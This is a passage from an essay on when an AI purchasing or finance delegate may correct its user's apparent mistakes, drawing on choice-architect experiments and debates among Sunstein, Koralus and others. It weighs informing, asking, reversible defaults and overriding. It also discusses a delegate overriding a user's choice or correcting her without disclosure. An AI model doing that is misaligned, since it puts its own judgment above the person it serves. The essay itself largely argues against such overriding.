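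Architects set tighter limits for someone who described himself as impatient and often regretful than for someone who was impatient and happy about it. But the largest early payment they allowed differed by only about 31 cents, on a menu where it could be as much as 5 euros. Asking users whether they regret their impatience is therefore useful, but a developer may still give the answers too little weight.

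*Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) examined whether people intervene less in another person's choice when that person is well informed. The chooser picked between a safe sum and a lottery that paid nothing 20% of the time but was worth a euro more on average. Other participants, called choice architects, knew these odds and could intervene. In the first experiment, with 300 architects, they intervened less often the more sample draws from the lottery the chooser would see. In the second, with 600, 22% imposed an option on a chooser who knew nothing about the odds, but only about 8% did so when the chooser knew them exactly. Most people apparently regard ignorance as a much better reason to intervene than a choice they dislike.

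Grossmann also told architects which option an uninformed person would have chosen with full information, so an architect who wanted to help could have imposed that option. Many did, but not consistently. When the architect and the other person both preferred the safe sum, architects who intervened imposed it in 43 of 54 cases, but when both preferred the lottery, they imposed it in only 12 of 23. Grossmann estimates that architects gave their own preference a weight of 0.43 and the other person's 0.57. The margin of error for their own preference runs from 0.22 to 0.64, and in a simpler analysis its effect was indistinguishable from zero.

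The architects were choosing once for strangers, for small sums, and couldn't ask questions, so a developer with time and data might do better. But the two experiments suggest that developers may be quick to correct a user who spends too early, since patience looks virtuous, and slow to correct one who buys too much insurance, since nobody gets blamed for a safe choice. A language model's drift towards its own default could strengthen either tendency.

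What a company tells its users may also show how willing it is to override them. In Grossmann's experiment, about 80% of architects gave the other person the odds when they could. Among the 290 who could also intervene, 24% of those who withheld the odds went on to impose an option, compared with 6% of those who shared them. Only 13 people both withheld the odds and imposed an option, but a company that corrects its users without telling them the relevant facts deserves suspicion.

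### Does anyone know enough to correct a bias?

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argued in 2009 that planners lack the knowledge needed to correct other people's biases. Abdukadirov and colleagues, who draw on them, compare what a consumer chooses, what would be best for her, and what an expert thinks would be best for her. The expert can see only that her choice differs from the recommended one, and the mistake may be hers, the expert's, or both. An employee who puts nothing into the company pension may be procrastinating, or may have a separate retirement account that the expert doesn't know about.

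A delegate that correctly identifies a bias can still do harm by removing it. Suppose a user's washing machine has a 12% chance of breaking, so a warranty covers an average loss of 24 euros and is good value at 20. She believes the chance is 5%, which would make the average loss 10 euros, but her loss aversion makes her weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily. The warranty therefore seems worth 22.50 euros to her and she buys it, so her two mistakes cancel out. A delegate that corrects only her loss aversion will value the warranty at 10 euros and decline it, leaving her worse off than if it had copied both mistakes.

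Sunstein accepts that planners may ignore differences between people, make the same errors as everyone else, and give in to private interests. He replies that these objections are too abstract, because they depend on facts that vary by setting. The risk of error is also why he prefers mild measures, such as disclosure, warnings and defaults. People can ignore or refuse these, and may well have good reasons to refuse. He adds that some design is unavoidable, since a form must have some default.

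Koralus doubts this last point. He argues that many ways of presenting a choice produce much the same results, and that a default nobody designed to influence people differs from one built for that purpose, as an old town that grew gradually differs from a planned one. His objection is weaker against a personal delegate, because someone deliberately builds it and it has to buy something. But the builder can still choose whether it steers the user or asks her.

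Detailed data on one person answers part of the knowledge objection. A delegate that can see the user's accounts will find the separate pension, so it doesn't have to treat her like the average employee. For the washing machine, data on the product would help more than data on her, because it would reveal the 12% breakdown rate and let the delegate correct her belief before doing anything about her loss aversion.

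The user's data are less useful for working out what she is trying to do. Suppose she already sends 200 euros a month to an account without a card because she knows she would otherwise spend it. A delegate might see only that she runs short before each payday and conclude that she needs to save more. If it moved another 100 euros, it would be correcting a bias she had already dealt with. More bank statements wouldn't necessarily show why she made the transfers, and they couldn't show how much saving is enough. The delegate can ask her, which is its main advantage over a government planner.

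### Informing, asking, defaults and overriding

When a delegate suspects a mistake, it can tell the user the relevant fact, ask her what she wants, correct the mistake but let her undo the correction, or correct it and refuse to change it back.

Giving the user information does the least harm if the delegate is wrong. Abdukadirov and colleagues make this point about patients with chronic illnesses who don't take their medicine, some because they forget and others for different reasons. A reminder helps those who forget, and the others can ignore it, but a measure that pushes everyone towards one choice can harm people whose reasons its designers misjudged. Information helps less with the savings, since the user already knows her plan.

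Asking gives her the decision but costs her time. As a rough rule, the delegate should ask before a correction when

(1 − p) × L > c,

where p is the chance that she would want the correction, L is what she loses if she doesn't, and c is what the interruption costs her. Suppose an interruption is worth a euro to her. If the delegate is 95% sure about the generic painkiller and a mistake would cost her 4 euros, the expected loss is 20 cents, and it can buy the generic and tell her afterwards. If it is only 50% sure about the health plan and the wrong one would cost her 200 euros, the expected loss is 100 euros, and it should certainly ask. The company shouldn't estimate p from its own view of what sensible people want, since the choice architects made exactly that mistake.

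Koralus would like AI systems to ask questions that help people think instead of steering them towards an answer. That suits choosing a health plan or a pension, but someone who has delegated her grocery order probably doesn't want to answer a series of questions about it. The way the delegate words a question can also steer her.

A reversible default reduces L, because the user can limit her loss by undoing the correction. But defaults are more powerful in a delegate than on a form, because the delegate carries them out whether or not the user responds. This is true even if people don't respond to nudges, and Koralus cites a 2022 analysis that found no remaining evidence that they do once it allowed for journals' preference for positive results. The time allowed for reversal should therefore start when she sees the message, not when the delegate sends it.

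Overriding the user needs the most justification. Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge when nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes keep him from crossing even if he knows.

A delegate could use soft paternalism in an emergency. If its user tells it to send 5,000 euros to an account that her bank has linked to fraud, it could hold the payment until it has warned her about the link. The loss would be large and hard to reverse, and she can check the warning with the bank. If she understands the warning and still wants to pay, the delegate should send the money. It could refuse at that point only if she had instructed it to in advance, for example by telling it to block payments above a certain amount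 for a day. Without such an instruction, her loss aversion and ordinary payday spending wouldn't justify even a temporary hold.
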